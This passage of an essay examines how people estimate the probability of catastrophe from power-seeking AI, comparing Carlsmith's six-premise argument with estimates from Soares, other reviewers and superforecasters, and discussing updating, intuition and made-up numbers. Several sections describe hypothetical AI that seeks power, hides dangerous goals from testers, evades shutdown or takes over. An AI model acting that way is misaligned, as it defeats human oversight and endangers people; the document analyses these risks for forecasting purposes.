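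Raising either of the two 40% figures to 100% would increase the total most. Someone who was certain that alignment would be hard, but agreed with everything else, would get 13%, as would someone who was instead certain that trillion-dollar failures would end in disempowerment. Someone certain of both would get 32%. Being certain about incentives would raise the total only to 6.4%. Carlsmith put incentives at 80% to allow for the possibility that collections of specialised systems would do most of the work without any of them planning in the way that worried him. One critic mocked this as a 20% chance that nobody would even try to build AI that acts on its own plans, which is a broader claim.

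### Carlsmith's doubts about his own method

Carlsmith warned readers that his argument might suffer from the multiple-stage fallacy. He accepted that some routes to catastrophe don't require all six premises to be true. For example, a laboratory could release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. He therefore called his estimate a lower bound and suggested adding a percentage point or two. His estimate excludes catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people or does damage without seeking power.

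He also wrote a version with three premises, giving 65% for timelines, 35% for alignment difficulty and 20% for a catastrophe if people use the misaligned systems. These multiply to 4.6%. If the extra premises had been pushing his answer down, the shorter version should have given a higher one. But he already knew the longer version's answer and admitted that he was used to thinking in six steps, so this is a weak test. He added that a short argument can hide how many things have to go wrong.

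Carlsmith's estimates were also unstable. Using low and high values for each premise gave an overall risk of about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note putting the risk above 10%.

### Soares's 77%

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought Carlsmith's 5% estimate was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he gave his own probabilities for the three-premise version.

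| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Soares's figure divided by Carlsmith's |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Timelines | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| Alignment difficulty | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
| Catastrophe from systems in use | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |
| All three | 4.6% | 77% | 17 |

Carlsmith and Soares disagree most about what happens once people are using misaligned systems. Carlsmith expected "warning shots", failures bad enough to frighten governments and companies but small enough to survive. Soares expected few, because he thought an AI system able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be able to kill everyone. He also expected people to waste any warning shots they got. He argued that the coronavirus pandemic was a warning shot about biological risks that cost some ten trillion dollars, yet governments still hadn't stopped gain-of-function research. That research has doubtful benefits and few defenders,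 while AI's defenders are far richer.

Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but replied that much smaller accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had turned many people against nuclear power. If an AI system killed 50 million people before anyone regained control, he expected research bans and perhaps threats of war against countries that built large computing clusters. Soares agreed that this might change things, but thought such a partial disaster too unlikely to rely on. They therefore disagree mainly about the size of the gap between AI that can do serious damage and AI that nobody can stop, and less about how people react to disasters.

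Soares expected solving alignment to take longer than the time between one team building a sufficiently capable system and someone else using one recklessly, though he did not claim that the problem was extraordinarily hard. Carlsmith expected researchers to spend years working with increasingly capable systems and learning from experience. He doubted that the outcome would depend on a single moment when somebody switches on a system and hopes for the best.

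### Whether the form of the argument lowers the answer

Soares suspected that the number of premises had largely determined Carlsmith's answer. Someone who gives every premise about 50% gets Silver's 2% from six premises and 12.5% from three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. But Carlsmith's own three-premise answer was 4.6%, and reviewers of his six premises gave estimates from almost zero to 65%. The number of premises therefore doesn't dictate a particular answer, though using more of them may still lower people's estimates.

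Soares found some sign of this in his own numbers. He quickly gave the six premises 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%, compared with 77% on his short version. If the systems are feasible, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 19% on his long version, roughly twice the 10% on his short one. He took this as evidence that he hadn't raised his later probabilities enough.

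He also objected that Carlsmith had made catastrophe depend on a series of conditions while leaving many ways to survive. As an illustration, he made survival depend on a series of conditions instead. Humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, an easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Multiplying chances of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions gives only a 22.5% chance of survival.

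Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive even if not all three conditions hold. Suppose people are sure to survive if all three hold and have an even chance otherwise. Their chance of survival is then 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.5, or about 61%, compared with 22.5% if survival required all three.

Eli Lifland, one of the AI 2027 forecasters, had a related complaint. He thought readers of Carlsmith's premises tend to imagine one dangerous system, when many companies and governments might build them and the world has to reach a state in which nobody will release one. If each of ten developers independently has a 20% chance of releasing a system that ends in catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 89%. The developers would not be independent, since they learn from each other's failures and from the same research, but Lifland's point is a good reason to consider very high probabilities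 for some premises.

Carlsmith's general answer was that some arguments do need many things to be true. Someone who predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you should multiply the probabilities of those events. When a hidden cause links the steps of an argument, he would make that cause a premise. For AI risk, possible hidden causes include very rapid progress in AI, general incompetence in governments and companies, and Yudkowsky being right about most things.

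The last of these suggests a check on the 5%. Suppose there is a 65% chance that the systems become feasible by 2070, and that if the pessimists are right, catastrophe would then be 90% likely. Someone who gives the pessimists a 10% chance of being right gets 0.65 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 5.9%, before counting any risk in the cases where they are wrong. To keep his original estimate, Carlsmith had to be more than 90% confident that the pessimists were mistaken. That confidence may have been justified, but the six premises do not make it obvious.

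### Predicting the end without the path

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares don't use a chain of probabilities. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die, and that people can foresee this without knowing how it would happen, just as someone playing chess against the best program can be confident of losing without being able to predict its moves.

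Predictions of this kind work when nearly every course of events has the same outcome. Chess players know this is true of chess because people have lost to strong programs many thousands of times. Nobody has such a record for superintelligence, so Yudkowsky and Soares need another reason to think the same is true of it.

In his comments on Carlsmith's report, Soares wrote that he thought the main obstacle to an AI gaining a decisive advantage over humanity was the quality of its thinking. A system that thought well enough could, for example, design tiny machines that spread unnoticed into everyone's bloodstream. Carlsmith replied that it was harder to describe how AI could take over without advanced nanotechnology, biotechnology or almost unlimited hacking. But he allowed that the largest danger might come from methods nobody has thought of.

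This puts much of the argument into a catch-all branch. The car experiment suggests that people give such branches too little weight, which favours Soares. But people who try to imagine a conflict with AI also fail to list all the ways of detecting, limiting or stopping the AI. A chess player would have a better chance if she could study weaker versions of the program first, take away its queen or turn it off. Soares thinks the dangerous version would arrive too suddenly for any of this to help, but that is itself a claim about the path events would take.

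The prediction also has stages, even if nobody multiplies their probabilities. AI systems have to end up with goals that conflict with human survival, and then they have to defeat humanity. Someone who gave each stage a 90% probability would put the risk at 81%, so near-certainty about the result requires near-certainty about both. Soares also told Carlsmith that humanity's odds would be much better if AI of this kind arrived after 2070, so he thinks the outcome depends on what happens beforehand.

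The book assumes that somebody builds superintelligence, so a comparison with Carlsmith should leave out his doubts about timelines. Leaving them out raises his original estimate only from 5% to 8%. Some of the remaining difference may come from his definition of advanced AI, which covers systems well short of superintelligence.

### Where the other reviewers disagreed

Twelve people, including Soares, Lifland and Kokotajlo, published reviews of Carlsmith's argument and gave their own estimates. Their overall probabilities of catastrophe by 2070 ranged from 0.00002% (one in five million) to over 77%. Open Philanthropy also paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 to have superforecasters review the argument, and 21 did. The table compares Carlsmith's figures with those of five reviewers and with the superforecasters' medians. Ben Garfinkel is an AI governance researcher, and Christian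 Tarsney and David Thorstad are philosophers.

| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failure | Disempower-ment | Catastrophe | Product | Overall estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | 5% |
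| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% | 1% |

Kokotajlo's overall estimate is well above the product of his probabilities for the premises. He worried about the multiple-stage fallacy and, as in the check above, gave some weight to the possibility that the pessimists were right.

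Moderate disagreements about individual premises can produce very different overall estimates. Kokotajlo's figures multiply to about 107 times Garfinkel's, though the two differ by at most a factor of five on any one premise. They differ most on alignment. Garfinkel thought developers might find it easy to select AI systems that don't seek power, and he doubted that human evolution was a good guide to how AI systems acquire goals.

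Some reviewers reached similar totals for different reasons. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both put the risk at about 2%. Wallace gave the timelines premise only a 10% chance, but gave a high-impact failure a 95% chance if the earlier premises were true. The engineer gave timelines 90% and a high-impact failure only 10%. New evidence that powerful AI was coming soon should therefore raise Wallace's estimate much more than the engineer's.

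Thorstad's estimate is so low mainly because of his figures for alignment difficulty and disempowerment. Replacing both with Carlsmith's 40% would raise his total to 0.7%. Ord and colleagues' argument about the particle collider also applies here. If there is a 1% chance that Thorstad's reasoning is badly mistaken and that the risk is really 5%, the total is at least 0.05%, about 2,500 times his figure.

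Thorstad (2026) has since explained part of his scepticism in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He accepts that power would help an AI system achieve many goals, but says it doesn't follow that the system would pursue power whatever the consequences. Money would help him too, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He says that supporting Carlsmith's argument requires showing that a wide range of AI systems would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

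Small errors in training would not be enough, since an AI system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. Thorstad discusses real failures, such as a program that was supposed to open chests but learned to collect keys. He thinks these mostly involve very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions too well to make similar mistakes on a disastrous scale. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

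This is good evidence that the model understood the moral problem, but much weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do when given real power. A system with dangerous goals could give the same answer, and Thorstad himself notes that it would have a reason to hide those goals. He may also be asking Carlsmith to show more than his argument needs. Carlsmith's high-impact failure requires only that some of the systems in use seek power, so most could behave well.

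Even if Thorstad is right that the usual arguments fail to establish the danger, that would justify lowering the probability of alignment difficulty, but not to one in a thousand.

### What the superforecasters' two answers show

The superforecasters' medians for Carlsmith's first three premises (timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty) multiply to 42%, compared with his 21%. Their medians for the other three multiply to only 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They thought dangerous systems were quite likely to be feasible, but that people would very probably keep the damage under control. One superforecaster gave disempowerment and catastrophe 0.1% each, which put that person's overall estimate of the risk near one in ten million.

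Their median overall estimate was 1%, about five times the product of their median estimates for the six premises. This gap could arise even if each of them simply multiplied their own six estimates, so it doesn't show that their intuition about the whole question was more pessimistic than their judgement of its parts. Suppose three forecasters judge two premises. The first gives 90% and 10%, the second 10% and 90%, and the third 10% and 10%. Their products are 9%, 9% and 1%, so the median product is 9%. But the median for each premise is 10%, and multiplying those medians gives only 1%. Testing whether people's intuitions differ from their models requires comparing each person's overall estimate with the product of that person's own premise estimates.

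Their other answers depended on the wording. They gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, half their figure for the systems in Carlsmith's first premise, which only need to beat humans at some important tasks. If general intelligence did exist by then, they saw a 6% chance that losing control of it would lead to extinction or drastically reduce humanity's potential by 2200. Multiplying the 40% by the 6% gives 2.4%, which is higher than their 1% for Carlsmith's question, but it covers another 130 years and doesn't require the catastrophe to happen in a particular way.

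Carlsmith moved only slightly towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how much their record on short-range questions should count for a question about 2070. He had also allowed already for many thoughtful people being less worried than he was. The tournament's results on short-range accuracy support his doubt about relying on that record, but they don't strengthen the case for his own figure.

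### Replacing each number with a range

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Alex Bates tried to improve on Carlsmith's calculation by allowing for uncertainty about each premise. His method draws a value for each premise from the range of people's estimates, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to simulate a large set of forecasts. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6%. He found that the risk was more likely than not to be below 3%, with about a one in three chance that it was below 1% and about a one in thirteen chance that it was above 35%.

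The 1.6% is a geometric mean, which is found by averaging the logarithms of the forecasts and converting back. It gives small values much more influence than an ordinary average does. Suppose an argument has two independent premises, and the right probability for each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of the four are below 10%, and their geometric mean is 9%. But their ordinary average is 25%, the same as giving each premise 50% and multiplying. The lower figure therefore comes entirely from the choice of average, not from using ranges.

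Bates defended his approach with the example of a buyer who hears that a house has about a 10% chance of burning down each year. A builder then tells her that a bad electrician named Smith wired some of the houses nearby. If Smith wired this one, the chance of fire is 50% a year, and otherwise it is 1%. These figures imply about an 18% chance that Smith wired it, so the house is probably safe. Bates is right that the buyer should find out who wired it before deciding what to do. Until she does, an insurer should still charge for a 10% risk. An insurer who instead used the geometric mean, about 2%, for many such houses would go bankrupt.

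Critics also asked what it would mean for AI to have a true risk that forecasters don't know. The condition of Smith's wiring is a physical fact about the house, whereas a range of opinions about AI mostly shows that people disagree. The twelve reviewers' overall estimates have an arithmetic mean of about 17%, a median just under 3% and a geometric mean of about 1%. Without Thorstad's estimate, the geometric mean is 2.7%, and a single estimate of zero would have made it zero.

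Another problem with drawing the premises separately is that it mixes optimists' numbers with pessimists'. Suppose one person gives two premises 90% each and another gives them 10% each. Multiplying each person's numbers gives 81% and 1%, which average 41%. If a program instead picks each premise's number at random from the two people, the average falls to 25%. The same mixing would lower Bates's results if people who expected alignment to be hard also tended to expect disempowerment, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did.

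Other readers pointed out that Bates had treated Carlsmith's six steps as the only route to disaster. He agreed that the risk of AI leading to something terrible was substantially higher than 1.6%, and that his results depended on the model's structure. He thought other structures might even give a lower estimate for the catastrophe he was studying. His best recommendation, to put more effort into learning whether the risk is high or low, doesn't depend on the 1.6% estimate.

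### What the breakdown achieved

Carlsmith said his main aim was to help people disagree productively, and he partly succeeded. His premises show where the superforecasters, who said 1%, disagreed with Soares, who said 77%. Both thought powerful AI was likely to be feasible by 2070, but they differed enormously about whether anyone could contain its failures. Another survey about when AI will arrive would do little to settle that. Evidence about how companies and governments respond to serious failures and about how quickly AI goes from causing damage to being unstoppable would be more useful.

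Other researchers have used the premises to organise evidence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches its claims to Carlsmith's and adds a separate one, that some AI systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are still in training. Researchers can test a claim like that on existing models, but not a total probability for 2070.

The wording of the premises limits how much we can learn from comparing the estimates. Carlsmith didn't say how large an incentive has to be to count as strong. Soares openly replaced Carlsmith's definition of the dangerous systems with his own concept, so some of their disagreement about the later premises may come from having different systems in mind. One anonymous reviewer gave the final premise less than 0.1%, while most gave it at least 70%, and may have misread it.

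Carlsmith also did not use the premises to explain the most important change in his own view. In his replies to Soares, he said he was thinking of revising his figure for disempowerment, because a world with trillion-dollar failures might already be close to losing control. Raising that figure from 40% to 80% would by itself raise his total from 5% to 10%. But when he announced that his estimate had risen above 10%, he gave only the new total, so readers could not tell which premises he had changed his mind about.

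## When argument and gut feeling disagree about AI risk

In his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith explains that he raised his estimate because of how he expected to react to the systems he was worried about, rather than because of any particular premise. His original figures implied that if someone built those systems, he would look at them and think humanity had a 92% chance of being fine. Soon after publishing the report, he realised that he expected to be very scared instead.

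He had therefore changed a calculated probability because of a feeling he expected to have. That makes sense only if the feeling would be evidence about the danger.

### Why Carlsmith came to trust his gut feeling less

When Carlsmith first heard about AI risk in 2013, he laughed and asked if it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later read the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and took the argument seriously, but the danger didn't feel real. He could picture the burnt cities of a nuclear war and the body bags of a pandemic, but he had no such image for AI. He asked someone at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute how to picture AI killing everyone, and the person answered "whirling knives".

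Emotionally, he still expected life to go on as normal. At the time he took this as evidence against the argument, since people can sense a flaw before they can say what it is. He later came to doubt that reasoning, because people also stay calm about things they know are coming. Some young men going to war would have said beforehand that the trenches would be awful and friends would die, but the reality still shocked them. Everyone knows they will die, but many people take it in only when a doctor shows them a scan.

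Feeling calm about AI is weak evidence of safety if people would be almost as likely to feel calm with a catastrophe coming. Suppose someone puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and that this far ahead she would have a 90% chance of feeling calm if the catastrophe were coming and a 95% chance if it weren't. Feeling calm should then lower her estimate only to about 9.5%.

Carlsmith also noticed himself reacting emotionally to things he had already expected. In 2022 a friend remarked that all sorts of intelligent agents would soon be living in simulations, and Carlsmith agreed. The following April, researchers described a simulated village where 25 AI characters lived their daily lives and held a Valentine's Day party. Reading about it made him feel more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation himself, though he had been almost certain he would see an experiment like this.

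Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, shows how little such an experiment could justify. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E)

P(E given H) can't be more than 1, so the evidence can multiply the probability of H by at most 1 / P(E). If Carlsmith had been 95% sure he would see such an experiment, seeing it could have raised the probability of H from 10% to at most about 10.5%.

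He had the same experience with language models. He had expected them to improve quickly, but he was still alarmed when he first used the latest ones.

### How far a forecaster can expect to change her mind

Carlsmith gives an example using GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". She puts the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her overall estimate should be:

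0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42

But someone judging from a distance may not feel how alarming such a model would be. If she says 20% where she would later say 50%, her overall estimate is only 18%. She might then agree to sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 if catastrophe happens. The sale goes through only if GPT-6 is scary smart, in which case she expects the ticket to be worth $20. If GPT-6 does turn out to be scary smart, she will think the ticket is worth $50 but have to sell it for $30.

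To avoid this, her probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities she might have later, weighted by how likely each is. This limits the chance that she will become much more worried. Suppose she is at 1% now, has a chance *q* of one day reaching 10%, and stops revising her estimate if she does. The futures where she reaches 10% contribute *q* × 10% to the average, and the others can't contribute less than zero. Since the average is 1%, *q* can't be more than 10%.

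Even that is generous, because it assumes she would drop to zero in every other future. If she would otherwise end up at 0.5%, the chance of reaching 10% is only about 5%.

The limit is very strict for people with extreme estimates. Someone with Thorstad's estimate of one in five million should give at most a 1 in 50,000 chance that her estimate will ever reach 1%. If she has always thought a very impressive GPT-6 likely, its arrival can't justify raising her estimate to 1%. Likewise, a pessimist who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should give at most a 1% chance that his confidence will ever fall to 99%.

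Carlsmith's own change looks less serious by this test. Someone whose estimate is 5% can consistently give up to a 50% chance of one day raising it to 10%, so his doing so doesn't show that he made a mistake. He isn't sure whether he had received new evidence or had been wrong in 2021, but he thinks it is better to admit a mistake than to keep a new estimate low for the sake of consistency. This seems right, because the rule can't show which of two inconsistent estimates is wrong.

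### When worry should rise predictably

A person can follow the rule and still predict which way her estimate will probably move. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election is also 99% sure that tomorrow's newspaper will make her more confident. Her expected confidence after reading it is still 99%, because there is a 1% chance that the newspaper will reduce her confidence to zero.

People should usually expect evidence to move them towards what they already think is true. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely should therefore usually expect to worry less as the years pass. Carlsmith describes an exception that he takes from Katja Grace, the researcher who led the AI Impacts survey. A man in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill him. After one mile, he will pass a sign only if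 there is no waterfall. His risk of death is now 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%. There is an 80% chance that he will see no sign, which would raise his risk to 10%.

Someone may think there is an 80% chance that advanced AI will arrive and a 10% chance that it will be disastrous if it does. She should then put the risk of disaster at 8% today and, unless she learns something else in the meantime, at 10% when the AI arrives. If it then proves harmless, her estimate will fall. So she can reasonably expect to become more worried about a disaster that she thinks probably won't happen.

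But she can expect an increase of only two percentage points. If she would jump to 50% when advanced AI arrived, she should already be at 40% or more.

The example also assumes that nobody can tell a big waterfall from a small one until it is close. Carlsmith expects at least some early clues about AI. He objects to people who treat bad signs as support for their fears but refuse to be reassured by good ones. If a failed safety test would raise someone's estimate of the risk, passing the test should lower it, though perhaps by much less.

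This makes it hard to judge people who became more worried as the AI models of 2025 and 2026 appeared. Someone may have learned that progress was faster than she expected, or she may only have become more worried about something she already believed. To tell which, she needs a record of what she expected. Kokotajlo had put on record only about a 4% chance of the acceleration that he and his colleagues now believe is happening. If they are reading the evidence correctly, they changed their minds about dates in response to a real surprise. The sceptics in the tournament's follow-up also put their expectations on record, saying that a finding that AI systems could evade shutdown would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. A sceptic who goes to 20% on that finding alone was therefore wrong about how she would react.

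### Whether fear is more accurate up close

A forecaster can also satisfy the averaging rule by deciding in advance to ignore her future fear. Someone with a phobia of flying knows she will think a crash more likely once she is on the plane. She shouldn't raise her estimate now, because she has good reason to think the fear will be misleading.

Carlsmith accepts this but tends to trust his future self about AI, because he will have seen more by then. He also thinks some things are easier to grasp up close. He says he trusts a soldier to know what a casualty means, even though a journalist may have the accurate number of casualties.

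This comparison weakens his case. A probability of catastrophe is more like the journalist's count than the soldier's understanding. Seeing a very capable AI system might make a person care much more about a 5% risk without giving her any reason to think the risk is 10%. She also lacks the practice with feedback that Kahneman and Klein require, since nobody has faced a series of such systems and learned which ones were dangerous. The history of calm soldiers shows that feelings can be too weak at a distance, but it doesn't show that being close to the danger makes them accurate.

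Her fear would still be useful if it made her notice something specific she had left out of her estimate, such as how easily a system could persuade people to help it. She could then revise the estimate to account for it. Carlsmith also allows that familiarity can make feelings too weak. People get used to new AI quickly, and a machine they use at home may not seem like the dangerous thing they once imagined.

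### Reasons to distrust a persuasive argument

The failures of gut feeling matter less if arguments are even less reliable. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander (2013) defends people who refuse to accept a conclusion even though they can't find a flaw in the argument for it. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around disasters caused by the planets, and thought he was obviously right. He then thought the same of the rebuttals, and of the replies to the rebuttals. When he read other eccentric historians, their theories all seemed practically proven but contradicted each other, so he concluded that he couldn't judge arguments in this field and should believe the professors.

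Suppose one in twenty strange theories is true, and a reader finds all the true ones convincing. If she also finds half of the false ones convincing, a theory that convinces her has about a 9.5% chance of being true. If she finds all the false ones convincing, the chance is 5%, the same as for a theory she hasn't evaluated.

Alexander thinks most people are right to avoid acting on clever arguments, since otherwise any swindler could talk them into anything. A law student who commented on a repost of the essay had found many convincing legal and scientific arguments for compulsory sterilisation while studying the history of eugenics. When the US Supreme Court upheld it, Pierce Butler was the only justice to dissent, and he gave no reasons. But Alexander admits that only people who take strange arguments seriously can discover that a belief everyone shares is false.

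Alexander's essay gives less support to people who dismiss AI risk than it may seem to. Historians of the ancient world agree that Velikovsky was wrong, so a reader who stops judging the arguments herself can defer to them. Specialists in AI disagree with each other, and their median estimate of extinction caused by AI was 3% in the tournament, so a reader who defers to them won't end up near zero. Alexander himself puts the chance that AI destroys all humans before 2100 at 20% in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*.

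A cautious reader might sensibly wait for leading scientific journals to endorse the argument, but the averaging rule still applies to her. If there is a 10% chance of such an endorsement, and it would raise her estimate of the risk to 1%, her estimate should already be at least 0.1%.

She can also consider explicit reasoning without having to follow it, as she would the advice of a friend who is often wrong but whose weak subjects she knows. It helps to ask where her theories have worked better than her habits, and whether several independent arguments support the same conclusion. If an argument implies that she should do something drastic, she should ask what she concretely expects to happen, and why that differs from the argument's conclusion.

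Carlsmith similarly warns that people who ask others to ignore their gut feelings may be trying to get past an important defence, and he tells readers to be more wary than usual when he questions theirs. He still thinks a person who claims to believe something but doesn't feel or act like it should stop and wonder why.

His views also change from day to day. On some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others the story of AI systems deceiving everyone and seizing power sounds oddly specific. Grace suggested to him that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once. If so, forecasters should average their estimates over many days before reporting one. Someone whose estimate is 30% on one day in five and 1% on the others should report about 7% on any day.

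### Putting numbers on a feeling

These calculations all require people to turn their feelings into numbers, which Carlsmith warns can become silly. Someone pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato might say one in 10⁵⁰ and then, on reflection, one in 10⁴⁰. The averaging rule implies that she should have thought such a large change almost impossible. But she was only trying to end the conversation, and never had a settled belief for the new number to contradict.

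Yudkowsky makes a broader objection in *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*. He thinks the laws of probability always hold but that people are often better off not calculating with them, as when a fielder catches a ball, an example Gigerenzer also uses. He writes that "numbers should come from numbers". Someone who turns a vague feeling into "one in a thousand" shouldn't expect such things to happen about once in a thousand times, and the figure makes a guess seem more reliable than it is.

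Yudkowsky mainly criticizes a conference talk that made the same kind of argument about the Large Hadron Collider as Ord and colleagues. The speaker put the chance of a flaw in the safety argument at 1 in 1,000 or more, and did the same for the chance of disaster given a flaw. Yudkowsky would have accepted the argument without the numbers. He thought the numbers made it seem that one more physics paper could settle the matter, even though the speaker could have made the same claim about any paper. He would have preferred to debate a general rule against experiments that nobody can prove safe, because that would remind people of other cases and of the rule's drawbacks.

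He also found an inconsistency in his own feelings. A machine with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would alarm him much more than the collider, but he doubted that he could make a million statements as secure as "the collider is safe" and be wrong only once. He left the inconsistency alone because changing one of the beliefs to make them agree might make him less accurate. That is reasonable, but he could see the problem only because he had put numbers on his feelings. *The Bayesian Mindset*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, points out that the theorems behind this way of thinking require people only to act as if they had consistent probabilities, not to write them down. But it is hard to check whether they are consistent without writing any down.

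Alexander makes the opposite case in *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (2013), without mentioning Yudkowsky's essay. He uses a well-known problem about a woman with a positive mammogram. In the usual version, 1% of the women tested have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. Most doctors put the woman's chance of having cancer at about 80%, but the correct figure is 7.8%. A doctor who couldn't remember how common the disease was and guessed 5% would calculate a chance of about 30%. Although her guess would be five times too high, her answer would be much closer than those of colleagues who relied on intuition.

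But the doctor has data on how well the test works and has to invent only one number, while someone estimating AI risk has to invent nearly all of them. Doing the arithmetic corrects mistakes in combining numbers, which is what the doctors get wrong, but it doesn't make the numbers more accurate. So someone using made-up numbers can tell that 18% today doesn't fit with 50% tomorrow without knowing whether either is right.

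Alexander wants both a calculated answer and an intuitive one, because they tend to go wrong in different ways. He thinks intuition is bad with quantities, and cites an experiment in which people would pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as 200,000. But intuition is good at stopping people from giving everything they own to a cult that promises an enormous reward. One of his readers suggested being suspicious of any surprising conclusion that depends on a made-up probability below 1 in 10,000.

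In his later defence of such numbers, Alexander argues that "unlikely" could mean 5% or 25%, and that people might act differently on each. He denies that giving a number means claiming special knowledge. Someone can give the same 50% chance of heads for a coin she knows is fair and for one she knows is biased in an unknown direction.

Those two coins also show that a single probability leaves out how much new evidence would change it. After one toss lands heads, the fair coin still has a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. If the other coin's bias was equally likely to be anything, its chance is now 67%. Two people who both put AI risk at 5% may differ in the same way. One might barely change their estimate whatever the next AI model does, while the other expects to end up near either zero or 50%. They should say how much they expect their estimates to move, especially if somebody is deciding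 whether to act now or wait for more evidence.

### Dividing money among several catastrophes

Intuition can also fail when the probabilities are given. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked 2,072 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million among projects against three independent catastrophes. Participants saw how likely each catastrophe was and how much the money would reduce its probability. Their task was to maximize the chance that none of the three happened.

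Humanity has to survive all three, so the chance of success is the product of the three survival probabilities. A given increase therefore helps most when it goes to the lowest probability. Elga and colleagues compare two catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the 4% to 9% gives an overall chance of 0.09 × 0.4, or 3.6%. Raising the 40% to 80% gives only 0.04 × 0.8, or 3.2%.

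The best way to divide the budget depends on the chance of surviving each catastrophe, divided by how much the whole budget would raise that chance. Catastrophes with a lower ratio should get more money. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 60% chance of surviving another, and the whole budget could add 30 percentage points to either. Spending it all on the first gives a 24% chance of surviving both, an even split gives about 19%, and spending it all on the second gives 9%.

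Participants spread the money too evenly. They gave more to projects where it would achieve more, but paid too little attention to the odds of survival. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple rule to people's choices and to the best possible choices. In the first experiment, people's response to what the money would achieve was about 80% as strong as it should have been, but their response to the odds of survival was only about 27% as strong as it should have been. Carelessness would probably have weakened both responses, so it doesn't easily explain the difference.

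Participants in one version were given part of the calculation, the number of times the full budget would multiply each survival probability. Their choices were no better, and 59% failed a check of whether they were following the task, compared with about a third in the other versions. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with an estimate of how much it would reduce the overall risk. Decision-makers would choose among the plans after a computer had done the multiplication.

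The participants were members of the public, and the survival probabilities ranged from 1% to 99%. The mistake matters much less when all the risks are small. If humanity has a 95% chance of surviving AI and a 95% chance of surviving pandemics, adding two percentage points to either is worth the same. But someone who agrees with Soares that AI has a 77% chance of ending in catastrophe should value two extra points on AI about four times as much as two on pandemics.

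## Choosing between charities: one chain of reasoning or several perspectives

The people in Elga's experiment knew how much good each project would do, but donors comparing real charities have to rely on estimates. In 2011 GiveWell, an American organisation that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, checked a widely cited figure from *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a report by the World Bank, the World Health Organization and two other bodies. The report estimated that treating intestinal worms cost $3.41 for each DALY (disability-adjusted life-year) prevented, and only promoting hygiene looked like better value. A DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death.

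GiveWell's staff corresponded with six scholars for months before they obtained the spreadsheet behind the figure. GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* reports that the spreadsheet contained five errors. Correcting them raised the estimated cost about 96-fold, to $326.43. The people who produced the estimate confirmed the main errors.

Nearly all the calculated benefit came from preventing one symptom, a mental impairment caused by roundworm. The spreadsheet implied that about 22% of Latin American children aged 5 to 14 had it, when the right figure was about 0.23%. Because of a misread table, the spreadsheet counted all the children at risk as ill and applied a figure for a million children to only 208,530. An official list had also swapped the severity ratings of two symptoms, so the impairment was rated nearly as bad as blindness instead of about as bad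 as anaemia. Together, these errors overstated the benefit of preventing this symptom by a factor of roughly 1,800. The total changed less because the errors for other symptoms were smaller.

A rough check would have exposed the problem. If 22% of the region's 110 million children were so badly impaired, they alone would lose about 11 million years of healthy life each year. The official figure for roundworm worldwide was 915,000 years.

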